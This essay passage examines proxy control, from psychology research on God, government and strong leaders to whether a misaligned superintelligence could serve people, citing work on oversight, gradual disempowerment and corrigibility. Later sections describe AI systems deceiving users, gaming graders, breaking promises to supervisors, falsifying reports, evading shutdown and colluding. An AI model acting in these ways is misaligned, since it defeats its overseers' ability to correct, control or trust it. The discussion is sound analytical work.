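In another of the five studies, lowering people's sense of control made them more inclined to defend their social and political system. In the last study, the researchers instead challenged the usefulness of outside systems, and people then had a more exaggerated sense of their own control.

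Kay and his colleagues also found, in data from 67 nations, that lower personal control was associated with more support for government control. The man who lost his job could fit this pattern because he wants unemployment benefit, rather than because he needs order. *God and the Welfare State* describes a similar argument by Pitlik and Kouba, who found that people's demand for a welfare state is related to how much control they feel they have over their lives. People who think success doesn't depend on effort may see what the market gives them as less fair, and be more willing to rely on the government as a proxy that insures them.

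If God and government both supply order, losing faith in one should increase faith in the other. *For God (or) country* (Kay, Shepherd and colleagues, 2010) reported four studies that support this prediction. Scientific American's *In God We Trust* describes each of them. The first questioned Malaysian university students two weeks before and two weeks after the country's 2008 general election. Before the election, students saw more instability, defended the government's legitimacy less and believed more in a controlling God than after it. But other things may have changed during that month, and the study had no comparison group without an election.

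The second study avoided this problem by assigning Canadian students at random to read one of two invented articles about their government. Students who read that the government was close to collapse believed more in a controlling God than those who read that it was in excellent shape. In the third study, doubts about the government again increased belief in a controlling God but not belief in God as a source of meaning. This makes it less likely that students turned to God because the article had hurt their national pride.

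For the fourth study, the researchers wrote fake articles from the journal *Science*. Participants who read that God could not intervene in the universe, even if he existed, rated their country's political system more favourably than those who read that he could intervene. They may have wanted to restore a sense of order, as the researchers think, but someone who has just read that God can't help also has a practical reason to value a working government.

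Kay suggested in Kellogg Insight's *Government or God?* (2010) that religious belief might be stronger in countries with unstable governments. Comparing countries could not easily test this, because those with unstable governments also tend to be poorer and to offer less help to people who are ill or out of work.

### Repeating the first experiment

The 2008 experiment with the pleasant memories had only about nine people in each group. Hoogeveen and colleagues calculated that an experiment that small would have had only a 12–17% chance of detecting the effect, even if it were as large as later research suggested. Other researchers had repeated the test within broader studies, but most of these repeats were also small and gave weak evidence. The only compelling evidence came from a conference poster, whose graph seems to show an average belief of about 7.8 on a scale that ends at 7. Hoogeveen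 and colleagues asked the poster's researchers about it but got no reply.

Hoogeveen's team, which included Kay, therefore repeated the experiment with 829 people, fixing their methods and analysis in advance. They ran it in the United States, where most people believe in God, and the Netherlands, where most do not. The table shows average belief in a controlling God on the 7-point scale. The last column shows how many times better the data fitted "no effect" than the predicted effect, after adjusting for how religious people were.

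| Country | Participants | Belief after recalling total control | Belief after recalling no control | Evidence for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 438 | 2.76 | 2.55 | 5.4 to 1 |
| United States | 391 | 3.20 | 3.37 | 11.2 to 1 |

The memories did not increase belief among participants in either country, or change how much control they felt they had over their lives. Participants had nevertheless followed the instructions and recalled events that they rated as much less controllable. One American in the no-control group described a neighbour who quietly paid for dinner, which seems unlikely to make anyone fear that the universe is random.

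We can therefore learn little from the replication about what happens when people really feel they have lost control. *Lacking Control*, a report of two experiments, suggests that unpleasant events might have worked better. People who lacked control in bad circumstances were more likely to see patterns that weren't there, while those who lacked it in good circumstances saw fewer. This may help defend the theory, but the 2008 experiment also used pleasant memories, so its result was probably a fluke.

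Hoogeveen and colleagues found that Americans who generally felt less in control of their lives believed somewhat more in a controlling God (Kendall's τ = −0.14), but found no such relation among the Dutch (τ = −0.01). Americans who feel less in control may turn to God for order, as the theory predicts, but people who already believe that God runs their lives may also conclude that they don't run them themselves. The researchers suggest that the Dutch, who have a strong welfare state and are less religious, may look to government or science instead, but did not test this.

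Gibbs, Kim and colleagues (2023), including Kay, argue that culture partly determines whether losing personal control makes the world seem disorderly. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers can use culture to explain almost any failure to find an effect. To avoid this, they would have to say beforehand which cultures should show the effect.

### The wider evidence

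Landau, Kay and Whitson's 2015 review combined 55 studies in which researchers had threatened people's sense of control. The average correlation between the threat and people's search for structure was 0.24, and the reviewers found no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successful studies more often than unsuccessful ones. Van Elk and Lodder reanalysed the data and concluded that the reviewers had overestimated the studies' standard errors, possibly through a coding error, and that this had hidden signs of publication bias. Adjusting for the bias reduced the correlation to 0.186 and the variance explained from about 5.8% to 3.5%.

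Van Elk and Lodder also ran seven experiments, reported in *Experimental manipulations of control do not increase illusory pattern perception* (2018). Threats to control had no effect on magical thinking, belief in conspiracies or the paranormal, or the tendency to detect agents where there are none. The corrected average may therefore still be too high. It also covers many ways of seeking structure, so it doesn't measure how much losing control affects trust in a government.

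Conspiracy theories can help test whether people want a controller even if he is hostile. *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* describes one such experiment. The researchers predicted that people whose control was threatened would be drawn to theories in which someone is in control, such as the claim that the Soviet Union started the hippie movement to weaken America, and less drawn to theories without an obvious controller, such as the claim that Osama bin Laden had died before the September 11 attacks and served as a scapegoat. Research on this question has not supported the prediction, according to Rigg (2021), in *Study suggests conspiracy theory beliefs are not used to compensate for perceived lack of control*. Perhaps people don't find a hostile controller comforting, or perhaps the threats in these experiments are too weak to make anyone look for comfort.

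People who feel they have lost control may also want to replace whoever is in charge. In the first study of *Political change as group-based control*, set in an economic crisis, participants in a low-control condition supported the main traditional opposition party less than those in a high-control condition. The researchers suggest that people can regain control as a group by voting for change. But the low-control group did not differ reliably from a neutral one, so the difference may have come from making the high-control group feel more in control. If the researchers are right, losing control could strengthen or weaken support for established institutions, depending on whether people blame them for the loss.

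Brief reminders of lost control probably do little to change what people believe about God or government. Years of unemployment or illness could have a larger effect, but researchers can't assign people to those, so the evidence about them comes mostly from surveys.

### The appeal of a strong leader

In *When the appeal of a dominant leader is greater than a prestige leader*, Kakkar and Sivanathan (2017) use survey evidence to argue that economic uncertainty makes people feel less in control, and that they then prefer a dominant leader to a prestigious one because the dominant leader seems more able to act. Dominant leaders are assertive and may use fear, while people follow prestigious leaders because they admire their knowledge or skill.

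In their first study, on the day of the last presidential debate of 2016, 750 Americans said how they would vote. A separate group had rated Donald Trump as more dominant and less prestigious than Hillary Clinton. People who lived in areas with more poverty, unemployment and empty housing were more likely to prefer Trump to Clinton, even after the researchers adjusted for political views. But the link was almost as strong for choosing neither candidate rather than Clinton (a coefficient of 4.27, compared with 4.51 for Trump). Clinton's party then held the presidency, so people in struggling areas may have been rejecting the government's record more than seeking a dominant leader.

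The second study asked 1,403 Americans what kind of leader they wanted for their town or city. Those in areas with more economic uncertainty preferred a dominant leader more strongly and a prestigious leader less strongly. This is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what people thought of two particular politicians.

The third study tested whether a feeling of lost control explains the preference. It used answers from 138,323 people in 69 countries, who had rated how much control they had over their lives and, on a four-point scale, the idea of having a strong leader who doesn't have to bother with parliament and elections. When unemployment rose, people felt less in control and liked this idea more. However, the feeling of lost control accounted for only roughly a fiftieth of the relation between unemployment and support for such a leader (a coefficient of 0.0002, compared with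 about 0.01 for the whole relation). With so many participants, even a negligible effect can be statistically reliable.

Jiménez, Flitton and Mesoudi (2021), in *When do people prefer dominant over prestigious political leaders?*, reanalyzed part of the same survey, covering 52,325 people in 54 countries. They used people's own reports of hardship, such as fearing for their jobs or going without food, instead of national unemployment. Most of these hardships were associated with more support for a strong leader. But after accounting for hardship, the researchers found no reliable relation between people's sense of control and their support for a strong leader.

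Hardship was also associated with more support for letting experts, instead of the government, make decisions. This is hard to explain with Kakkar and Sivanathan's account, because experts lead through knowledge rather than dominance. Jiménez and colleagues suggest that people in difficulty may want more leadership of any kind. Rule by experts and rule by a leader who can ignore elections also both reduce voters' influence. Such a leader has little reason to respond to the people who wanted him in power. His supporters may hope that he will get them jobs, but if he doesn't, they have given up their main way of replacing him.

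Whether a leader seems dominant also depends on the observer. Jiménez and colleagues found that people tended to see politicians who shared their ideology as prestigious and those who opposed it as dominant. So critics may think a leader's supporters crave a bully, while the supporters think they are following a capable person they admire.

Inequality may have a similar effect to hardship. Sprong, Jetten and colleagues (2019) concluded in *Our Country Needs a Strong Leader Right Now* that it increases people's wish for a strong leader. They studied 6,112 people in 28 countries and 515 Australians, and ran two experiments. The experiments matter because countries differ in many ways besides inequality. But people may want a strong leader for reasons other than order. A poor person in an unequal country may want someone powerful enough to make the rich pay more tax, which would be an attempt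 at proxy control.

In *Seeking Structure in Social Organization*, Friesen proposed that hierarchies appeal to people by offering structure. But Fritsche's team found that people who lack control welcome a stable hierarchy only when it implies that their own group can act. People therefore seem to care about what a leader will do and for whom, as well as whether anyone is in charge.

### Depending on the government and avoiding bad news

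People may come to trust a government because they depend on it. In *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* (2012), Steven Shepherd and Kay reported five studies about energy, the environment and the economy. They found that people who felt they didn't understand an issue felt more dependent on the government to deal with it. This made them trust the government more, and they then became less willing to learn about the issue. These people avoided information that was negative or might be.

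For example, a woman who doesn't understand how her state pension works has to rely on the government to pay it. The thought that the government had miscalculated would frighten her, so she decides the officials must know what they are doing. When she sees an article about a pension shortfall, she skips it. If the article is right, she loses years in which she could have saved more.

Her trust has grown because she needs the government, unlike a patient's trust in a doctor who has treated her well, so it isn't evidence that the government is competent. It also makes her worse at proxy control, because she can't complain about a shortfall she hasn't heard of or vote against the people who caused it.

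People who avoid mainly bad political news are more likely to be protecting their peace of mind than saving time. A simpler explanation for political ignorance is that learning about pensions takes time and one vote rarely changes anything, but that would be a reason to skip good news as well as bad. These studies come from the same line of research as the 2008 experiment, and after that experiment's failure they also need large independent replications.

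People may also lose confidence that they can influence politics. *Neoliberal Economic Policies' Effects on Perceptions of Social Justice and Sociopolitical Participation*, a study in Portugal, found that people who coped with uncertainty emotionally, or had self-defeating beliefs about it, felt less able to influence policy. This resembles Bandura's loop, but the results don't show which came first. Some of these people may have stopped trying to influence policy because trying had never worked.

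### Whether it makes people feel better

Most of this research measures what people believe about God, governments and leaders. It seldom measures whether they feel better afterwards, though the theory says they hold these beliefs because doing so relieves their discomfort. To test this, researchers would need to make people feel a real loss of control, let only some of them express faith in an outside power, and then compare the two groups' anxiety.

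The results might depend on how the outside power affects people's own control. Noordewier and Rutjens cite research by Proudfoot and Kay in which belonging to a stable and predictable organisation made people feel more capable. This makes sense because someone who knows the rules for getting a business licence can plan to get one, even if no official will bend the rules for her. *Prioritizing the bottom line over people in a crisis* similarly argues that supervisors affect employees' distress in a crisis by helping or hindering the employees' sense of control.

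This fits poorly with the glass analogy, in which outside control replaces personal control. In the 2008 research, people claimed more personal control when the researchers cast doubt on outside systems, but in Proudfoot and Kay's research, people felt more capable when the system around them was stable. Both results could be right, since people might exaggerate their control when they feel threatened and gain a more realistic confidence when they feel secure. But the theory needs to specify when each will happen, or researchers can use it to explain either result after the fact.

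Even if believing in a capable government calms the man who lost his job, he may not be better off. The belief could spare him needless worry and help him keep applying if the government is about to create jobs in his town, but it could also lead him to wait at home until his savings run out if the government has no such plans.

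## Whether a superintelligence with other goals could be anyone's proxy

If the jobs never appear, the man who trusted his government can help vote it out. He might have no such remedy against a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Suppose one runs a whole region's farms, power stations and hospitals, and everyone there has food, a home and good medical care. But its main goal is to do as much computing as possible, which none of the residents wants for its own sake. The system is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those of the people it affects, though it bears them no ill will. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) distinguishes aligned AI, whose goals all fit with ours, from friendly AI, which is well disposed to people but may have some goals they don't share. The system in this example might be friendly in that sense,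 but it isn't aligned.

One resident wants a knee operation. She also wants the valley she lives in to stay dry, but the superintelligence could use a reservoir there to cool its computers. It can easily give her both. She has no trouble reaching it, and it probably understands what she wants better than a human official would. So most of the problems that come up between a car owner and a garage don't arise.

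Whether it would help is less certain. Repairing a knee takes almost no resources, but leaving the valley dry would leave it with less computing power. Her requests may also make no difference, because it may have already decided from a scan whether to operate before she says anything. And she may be unable to judge the result. She will know if her knee stops hurting, but if the system reports that heavy rain flooded the valley, she can't check whether the system could have prevented the flood.

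### Why doctors and lawyers can be proxies

Human proxies also have their own goals. A surgeon may care mostly about her research, and a lawyer may want only his fee. Both can still be excellent proxies, so a difference in goals doesn't by itself rule out a superintelligence as a proxy. But something must make the proxy act on people's requests despite the difference.

Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and whoever carries it out the agent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes three sets of tools that principals use, all developed for human agents: incentives before the agent starts, monitoring while it works and enforcement afterwards.

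Pay is the most familiar incentive. A lawyer who gets a share of the winnings has a reason to win even if he dislikes his client. But an AI agent may not care about money. Developers could make it care, but *Governing AI Agents* quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's objection that an AI with an interest in its own resources would have the same conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) adds that principals who want to change an AI agent's incentives first have to understand what motivates it. The residents could still bargain if the superintelligence needed something from them, such as workers to maintain its power stations, but only until it built robots to do the work.

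Monitoring depends on how far the agent's abilities exceed the principal's. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of central banks, which know more about monetary policy than the politicians who oversee them. The politicians can still oversee the banks because the gap is limited. They have economists of their own, they can question the bank's governor, and anyone can look up the inflation rate. Similarly, a patient who can't assess her surgeon's advice can ask another surgeon, but no human could give her a competent second opinion on a superintelligence's advice.

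Rost separates reasoning that people can't see, which better tools for examining AI systems might reveal, from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access to it. People could ignore the reasoning and judge the system by its results, as they often do with doctors. But Rost points out that a superintelligence could anticipate and influence the measures people use to judge it.

Enforcement works only on agents who can't escape it. A hospital can dismiss a surgeon because she has no way to keep her job by force. A system that runs a region's hospitals and power stations could probably stop anyone from switching it off. The law forbids agents to help their clients' opponents or exploit their clients' secrets, but a court needs someone who can enforce its rulings against the system. A resident could switch to a rival system only if one existed, was about as capable, and would accept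 her as a client.

Rost argues that these safeguards would fail together. A central bank that explains itself badly still has to answer to legislators, who can replace its governor. With a superintelligence, each check would depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate something far more capable than they are. The argument seems slightly too strong, because people don't need to understand a machine to turn it off. But they need a switch the machine can't disable, and they need to know when to use it.

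Most doctors would treat their patients decently even if nobody were watching, because they care about them or want to be good doctors. Of everything that makes human proxies reliable, only this motive doesn't weaken as the proxy becomes more capable. A superintelligence might have a similar motive, but then its goals would be much closer to its principals' than the computing enthusiast's are.

### Four cases with invented numbers

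A superintelligence is so capable that its actions are certain to make a large difference. In the table, a person gets what she wants with probability 0.95 if the system acts and 0.05 if it doesn't. ΔP is therefore 0.9 times the effect of asking on the probability that the system acts, and only that effect varies.

| Invented case | Chance that it acts with a request | Chance that it acts without one | Chance of the outcome with a request | Chance without one | ΔP |
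|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient system | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Kind custodian that ignores requests | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Selective system, small request | 1 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Selective system, large request | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Conditional helper, while helping serves its goals | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Conditional helper, once helping no longer serves them | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

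The obedient system is a proxy only for the people it obeys, even if it has other goals. *Governing AI Agents* notes that for-profit companies are developing the most advanced AI agents, and that these agents do not by default show users the single-minded loyalty the law expects of human agents. If the region's superintelligence obeys its manufacturer, the resident has proxy control only if she can influence the manufacturer.

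With the kind custodian, she is nearly as likely to get her knee repaired as with the obedient system, but like the woman with the generous benefactor, she has no control. If the custodian has decided to flood the valley, nothing she says will stop it.

The selective system gives her real control over small things. A prisoner who can get any book he asks for has proxy control over his reading, though not over his release. But she could easily overestimate how much control she has. Suppose she makes 98 small requests a year and two large ones. Her average ΔP is then 0.71. If the two large requests matter as much to her as all the small ones together, the average weighted by importance is only 0.36.

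The conditional helper is the hardest to recognise because, until it changes, it behaves exactly like the obedient system. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that helping permanently stops serving its goals. The chance that it is still helping after ten years is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The expected ΔP of a request made ten years from now is therefore 0.9 × 0.35, or about 0.31. Ten years of granted requests would show that the system had been responsive, but not why, and whether it will remain responsive depends on its reason for helping.

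### Working for the grade

Researchers have found something like the conditional helper in existing AI models. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A model trained this way could learn to do what its users and developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what people want, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which of these it has learned.

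Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated what a model's grader rewards from what its developer wants. They trained copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while the leaders of OpenAI, the model's developer, want honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. In the coding task that followed, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular file-editing tool, and could finish only by breaking that promise.

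The experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, but only 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Before seeing any documents, the late version broke its promise about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing, so its behaviour changed mainly in response to learning that honesty would be rewarded.

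The pattern was similar when the models had an incentive to falsify reports. Højmark and colleagues also tested trivial choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, versions from later in training sided more with the grader against users and leaders, though the increase was uncertain on some tasks. Training changed the models' choices less when users and leaders disagreed. These versions had no safety training, so finished products may behave differently.

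If a model cares only about its reward, its users have influence only while the grader rewards pleasing them. Whoever controls the grader has more influence, since they can steer the model by changing what the grader rewards. So even this kind of model can be someone's proxy. But Højmark and colleagues warn that this control fails when there is no grader, when the grader makes mistakes, or when the people overseeing the model can no longer affect anything it cares about. A model might also try to take over the grading, and a superintelligence would be better able to do that than any current model.

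### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose their influence even if no AI system ever broke free. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and companies serve people both because people deliberately push them to, for example by voting or boycotting, and because they need people. A company needs workers and customers, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

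Kulveit and colleagues expect this to change if AI can do nearly all work better or more cheaply. Companies that keep human workers will lose business to those that don't. People will earn less, so companies will have less reason to sell them what they want. Governments will depend on taxing AI profits instead of wages. The researchers compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which need little from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Elections may continue, but the winners will increasingly rely on AI to advise them and write the laws.

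Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government changes an unpopular policy with probability 0.2 if nobody protests. While it needs people's work and taxes, a large protest raises the probability to 0.5. Later, when it gets its money and police from AI companies, the same protest raises it only to 0.25. The protesters' ΔP falls from 0.3 to 0.05, even though they still have the right to protest and nobody has seized power.

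The region's residents might not notice for a long time. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may grow richer while directing a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues also compare people in such an economy to cattle on an industrial farm, which have food and shelter but neither understand nor influence the system that provides them. The comparison is worrying for the residents because a farmer feeds cattle only while that serves his purposes.

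Some remedies could make matters worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can keep buying what they want, but the government gains economic power over them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that it isn't enough to make each AI system do what its designers intend. People as a whole might lose influence even while one system faithfully cuts a company's costs and another advises a minister.

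This mechanism is plausible but not inevitable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption. The comparison with oil states is also imperfect. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and many governments look after pensioners who no longer work. People can evidently keep some influence over institutions that don't need their labour, at least if they already had it. But Norway's soldiers and officials are still Norwegians, while Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which machines have replaced soldiers and officials too.

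### The kindly master

For the political philosopher Philip Pettit, people's inability to influence the custodian would matter even if it gave them nearly everything they want. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he holds that one agent dominates another by having the power to interfere in their choices more or less at will, even if the power is never used. His example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics but lets her say what she likes at election time. She has latitude but isn't free, because she speaks only with the employer's permission.

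Pettit told Persuasion that the Romans made this point with the case of a slave whose master is gentle and so gullible that the slave can easily outwit him. The slave can do almost anything he wants, but he is still unfree because he can do it only if his master allows it.

The example of the gullible master shows that domination is a different problem from a lack of proxy control. By Bandura's definition, the slave is an expert user of a proxy, and his ΔP may be close to 1. He is still dominated, because he would lose everything if the master became less kind or less gullible. The residents have neither freedom in Pettit's sense nor influence over the custodian, which is also unlikely to be gullible.

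People can accept a refusal without losing their freedom. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) illustrates Pettit's view with a man who wants to drink less. He gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet, and the friend promises to return it only at 24 hours' notice. When the friend refuses him a drink tonight, it is on terms the man chose. A superintelligence could likewise refuse people's requests without dominating them if those people had set the rules for refusing and could change them.

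Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue against creating even a benevolent superintelligence. He points out that the pets of kind owners are still pets. An AI that asked people what they wanted and then did it would be better, but he thinks it would still dominate them if they couldn't stop it. He holds that power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", so that people can remove a ruler who fails to convince them.

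Simpson thinks Pettit asks for the impossible. A person's neighbours could always band together against him, and so could anyone who might protect him from them. If that possibility alone makes him unfree, then everyone who lives in society is unfree, however decent their neighbours are. But Pettit asks only for enough security that people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Hostile neighbours would have to agree with one another, and any of them could refuse, whereas the custodian could act alone. Living under it is therefore more dangerous than living among other people, even if neither is perfectly safe.

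Luck also objects that Sparrow's argument would apply to God. Nobody can overrule God either, so by the same reasoning we should hope that God doesn't exist, which Luck finds hard to accept. He imagines a future in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, sets out to destroy other civilisations and its AI prevents it. An AI that could never defy people would have let this happen. Luck therefore thinks we should want as much freedom as we can have while someone is still able to intervene for the right reasons. He notes that parents have this kind of power over their children, and Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, also consider it appropriate for children to defer to their parents.

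Luck's argument is a good reason not to treat every form of domination as a disaster. But it defends a guardian who intervenes for the right reasons, whereas the custodian may flood a valley for the sake of its computers. Luck isn't confident that even a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of guardian. And unlike children, who grow up, the residents may never catch up with the system that looks after them.

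Boccacci (2023), in *Domination and Freedom*, takes a position between Pettit's and his critics', arguing that a benevolent master reduces the value of the slave's freedom rather than its amount. This makes it easier to compare domination with other losses. A resident with a painful illness might reasonably accept some domination in return for a cure, but she would be giving up something valuable even if the custodian never used its power against her.

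Kindness alone would not lead a superintelligence to give up its power over people. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an AI that cares only about people's welfare would not care whether they are protected from it or it just happens to treat them well. It would preserve their ability to overrule it only if it valued that ability for its own sake.

### Ways of keeping control

A superintelligence doesn't need to share all of people's goals to be their proxy. The region's system could still prefer computers to valleys if it reliably gave priority to the residents' decisions. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down. If developers managed to make a corrigible superintelligence, people could ask it for almost anything and also ask it to stop.

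Rost sees three obvious ways a superintelligence might stay within constraints. It might value accepting them, its design might make them impossible to evade, or it might not be capable enough to evade them. The last contradicts the assumption that it is a superintelligence, and no one has shown how to achieve either of the others at that level of ability. But Rost also leaves open the possibility that a superintelligence might conclude that it governs better if it keeps people's trust. It could then resemble a conditional helper that always has a reason to help. That is less secure than obedience, but many human arrangements last for generations because they continue to suit both sides.

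Rost's historical example is the Roman dictator, whom the Senate appointed in emergencies with full authority for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus took the post, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned. He could have kept power, at least for a while, but he lived among people who expected him to step down and could have punished him if he hadn't. Emergency powers have tended to outlast their emergencies when such pressures weakened.

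People could also try to bind a superintelligence before it becomes too powerful to bind. Sparrow accepts that a system designed to be unable to act against people's interests would leave them free. But he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he warns that the limit might lock in a mistaken idea of what people's interests are. A commitment to a procedure would avoid this second problem. For example, the custodian's authority could lapse every year unless the residents voted to renew it. The custodian might ignore their requests during the year, but they would still control whether its authority continued. Rost includes regular renewal in his description of how people might limit a superintelligence's authority.

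The vote would matter only as long as the residents could manage without the custodian. Rost expects that legislators who saw a superintelligence do one job well would hand it another, and then another, each time legitimately. After thirty years, nobody in the region might remember how to run a power station. This is Bandura's loop on the scale of a society. Even if the custodian were willing to step down as promised, the residents could be too dependent on it to let it. To keep the vote meaningful, they would have to keep training engineers and running some power stations themselves, even though the custodian would do it better.

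Several superintelligences could bring back two of the safeguards that patients rely on, second opinions and rivals. One system could check whether another was telling the truth about the flood, which no human could do. Rost thinks better design might solve the problem of depending on a single system, and suggests that any workable arrangement would need several systems checking one another.

How much this helps depends on how independent the systems are. Suppose, in an invented example, each of three systems fails to notice a broken promise 10% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss it once in a thousand times. But if there is also a 5% chance that they share a flaw that makes them all miss it, perhaps because their developers trained them in similar ways, the figure rises to about 51 in a thousand. The systems might also cooperate against the people they serve. *Governing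 AI Agents* warns that AI agents working for competing sellers may learn to collude on prices at their customers' expense.

Rivalry between superintelligences could keep them honest without giving either one a reason to care about the residents. Two that both wanted the valley might watch each other closely for decades and expose every lie the other told, yet not care whether anyone still lived there.

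## What people deferring to a superintelligence would feel

People who defer to a superintelligence could feel well represented while having almost no influence over it. To feel proxy control, they need only believe that it knows what they want, acts for them and does things because they ask, and all three beliefs could be false.

Someone who defers to a superintelligence may believe that it knows her and cares about her without believing that she influences it. She may think this if, for example, it repairs her knee before she mentions it. She might be content anyway, as many believers seem to be with a God whose mind they don't expect to change, but she would feel cared for rather than in control.

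Nobody has lived under a superintelligence, so predictions have to rely on how people feel about doctors, governments and gods, and on how they treat today's much weaker AI systems. How people would feel probably depends largely on what they know.

### Knowing that its goals differ

Suppose the system tells the residents that it cares most about computing. They can still believe that it responds to their requests, even if they can no longer believe that it acts for their sake, just as a client can rely on a lawyer who wants only his fee. Someone who keeps getting what she asks for should therefore feel some control over her own affairs, but little over what happens to the valley.

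Good service from a superintelligence may not make people feel in control. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, had people in the United Kingdom read about tax administration, welfare benefits and bail assessments handled by either humans or AI systems. When the description stressed how efficient the AI was, people trusted the government more but felt less in control. Both trust and felt control fell sharply when the description stressed that nobody could properly assess the AI's decisions, that the government could no longer do without it, or that citizens had no clear way to challenge it. Participants only read about these services, and years of quick tax refunds might change how people feel. But the experiment suggests that people could be pleased with the system and feel powerless at the same time.

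The comparison between breast cancer and AIDS patients doesn't show how distressing it would be to defer to a superintelligence, because the men with AIDS had doctors who could do less for them, and they also had more reason to distrust doctors. A superintelligence would be more capable than any doctor but might be less loyal than most.

Identification would probably not help the residents much. People who have lost control seem to turn to groups they can think of as "we", and few residents would include a system that plans to flood their valley. Compensatory control theory offers more hope, because it says people mainly need events to be orderly, and the system could publish its plans years ahead. But the evidence for the theory is weak, and a timetable for the flooding would do little to calm the residents.

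Their feelings would also depend on who else could be in charge. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) found that people chose AI more often when they trusted human advisers less. Residents who remember corrupt officials might prefer a machine with strange goals, though they would feel relieved rather than in control.

### Believing a deception

Suppose the system tells each resident that its only purpose is to serve her. If she believes it, she should feel as much control as she would over an obedient system. If she asks it to keep the valley dry and the valley floods, it tells her that the rain was exceptional and that it saved as many houses as it could.

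Reassurance can raise trust by itself. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* describes a study of nursing care plans made with the help of AI, in which people trusted the AI more if the plans stated that humans kept control of the decisions. A false statement might have raised trust just as much, since a patient reading a care plan can seldom check who decided what.

A system may also seem to be on someone's side just because it agrees with her. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people talked to AI models about their conflicts with other people. They trusted a sycophantic model, which agreed with them too readily, more than a model that didn't, and were more likely to want to use it again. But they also became less willing to repair the conflict. This may be because the sycophantic model mentioned the other person and that person's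 point of view less often.

The deceived residents could identify with the system more easily. It could present itself as the region's own and describe its successes as things "we" achieved, so that residents felt proud of it the way fans feel proud of a winning team. They would also believe that a kind and capable power was in charge, so compensatory control, if it works at all, should comfort them more than it would comfort people who knew the truth.

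Religion is the closest comparison, because a believer's trust can survive many disappointments. But a superintelligence could also talk to each resident and give her the explanation she was most likely to accept. If Shepherd and Kay's findings about government hold up, people who depend on the system and don't understand it will avoid bad news about it, and so might help to deceive themselves.

A system could mislead people without telling a direct lie. *AI, Pluralism, and (Social) Compensation* (2024) argues that an AI that adapts to a person while pursuing a different goal from theirs will tend to compensate for the difference. For example, a shopping assistant might learn that a customer distrusts its first suggestion, and so make the product it is promoting its second. As long as she doesn't notice, she has no reason to trust it less.

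### Seeing small requests granted

A resident who has heard nothing about the system's goals would judge it by what it does. It repairs her knee, adjusts her heating and finds her son a piano teacher, so she has good evidence that it takes her wishes into account in small matters. She may wrongly conclude that it would also do so when making decisions about the valley.

People seem to value getting what they chose. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people enjoyed an option more if they had chosen it, even when the choice was trivial or illusory. In the paper's own experiments, participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Only those who had chosen the AI rated its support as better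 than a human's. Some of them may have got on better with AI anyway, so the experiments don't show that the choice itself made the difference.

Many people who confide in AI already think they direct it. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of people who used AI for emotional support, 21 participants described having control over their conversations. Many also thought that users were mainly responsible if a conversation ended badly, though most were imagining someone else as the user.

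The best evidence on whether this feeling spreads to larger matters comes from *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, most of them at Google or the research firm Gemic, interviewed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore in 2025. The users commonly felt more able to shape their own lives. One musician said, "It feels like the AI is invested in my growth." But they rarely felt more able to influence the labour market, the government or AI itself. A German actor said of AI's effects on society, "I can't stop it."

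These users evidently distinguished small requests from large ones. The residents might find that harder because the system that adjusts their heating also controls the reservoir, while people in 2025 did not think a chatbot ran the labour market. Letting the residents approve the system's plans might not solve the problem. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that having the final say over whether to use an AI's output does not give a person control over the action the AI carries out.

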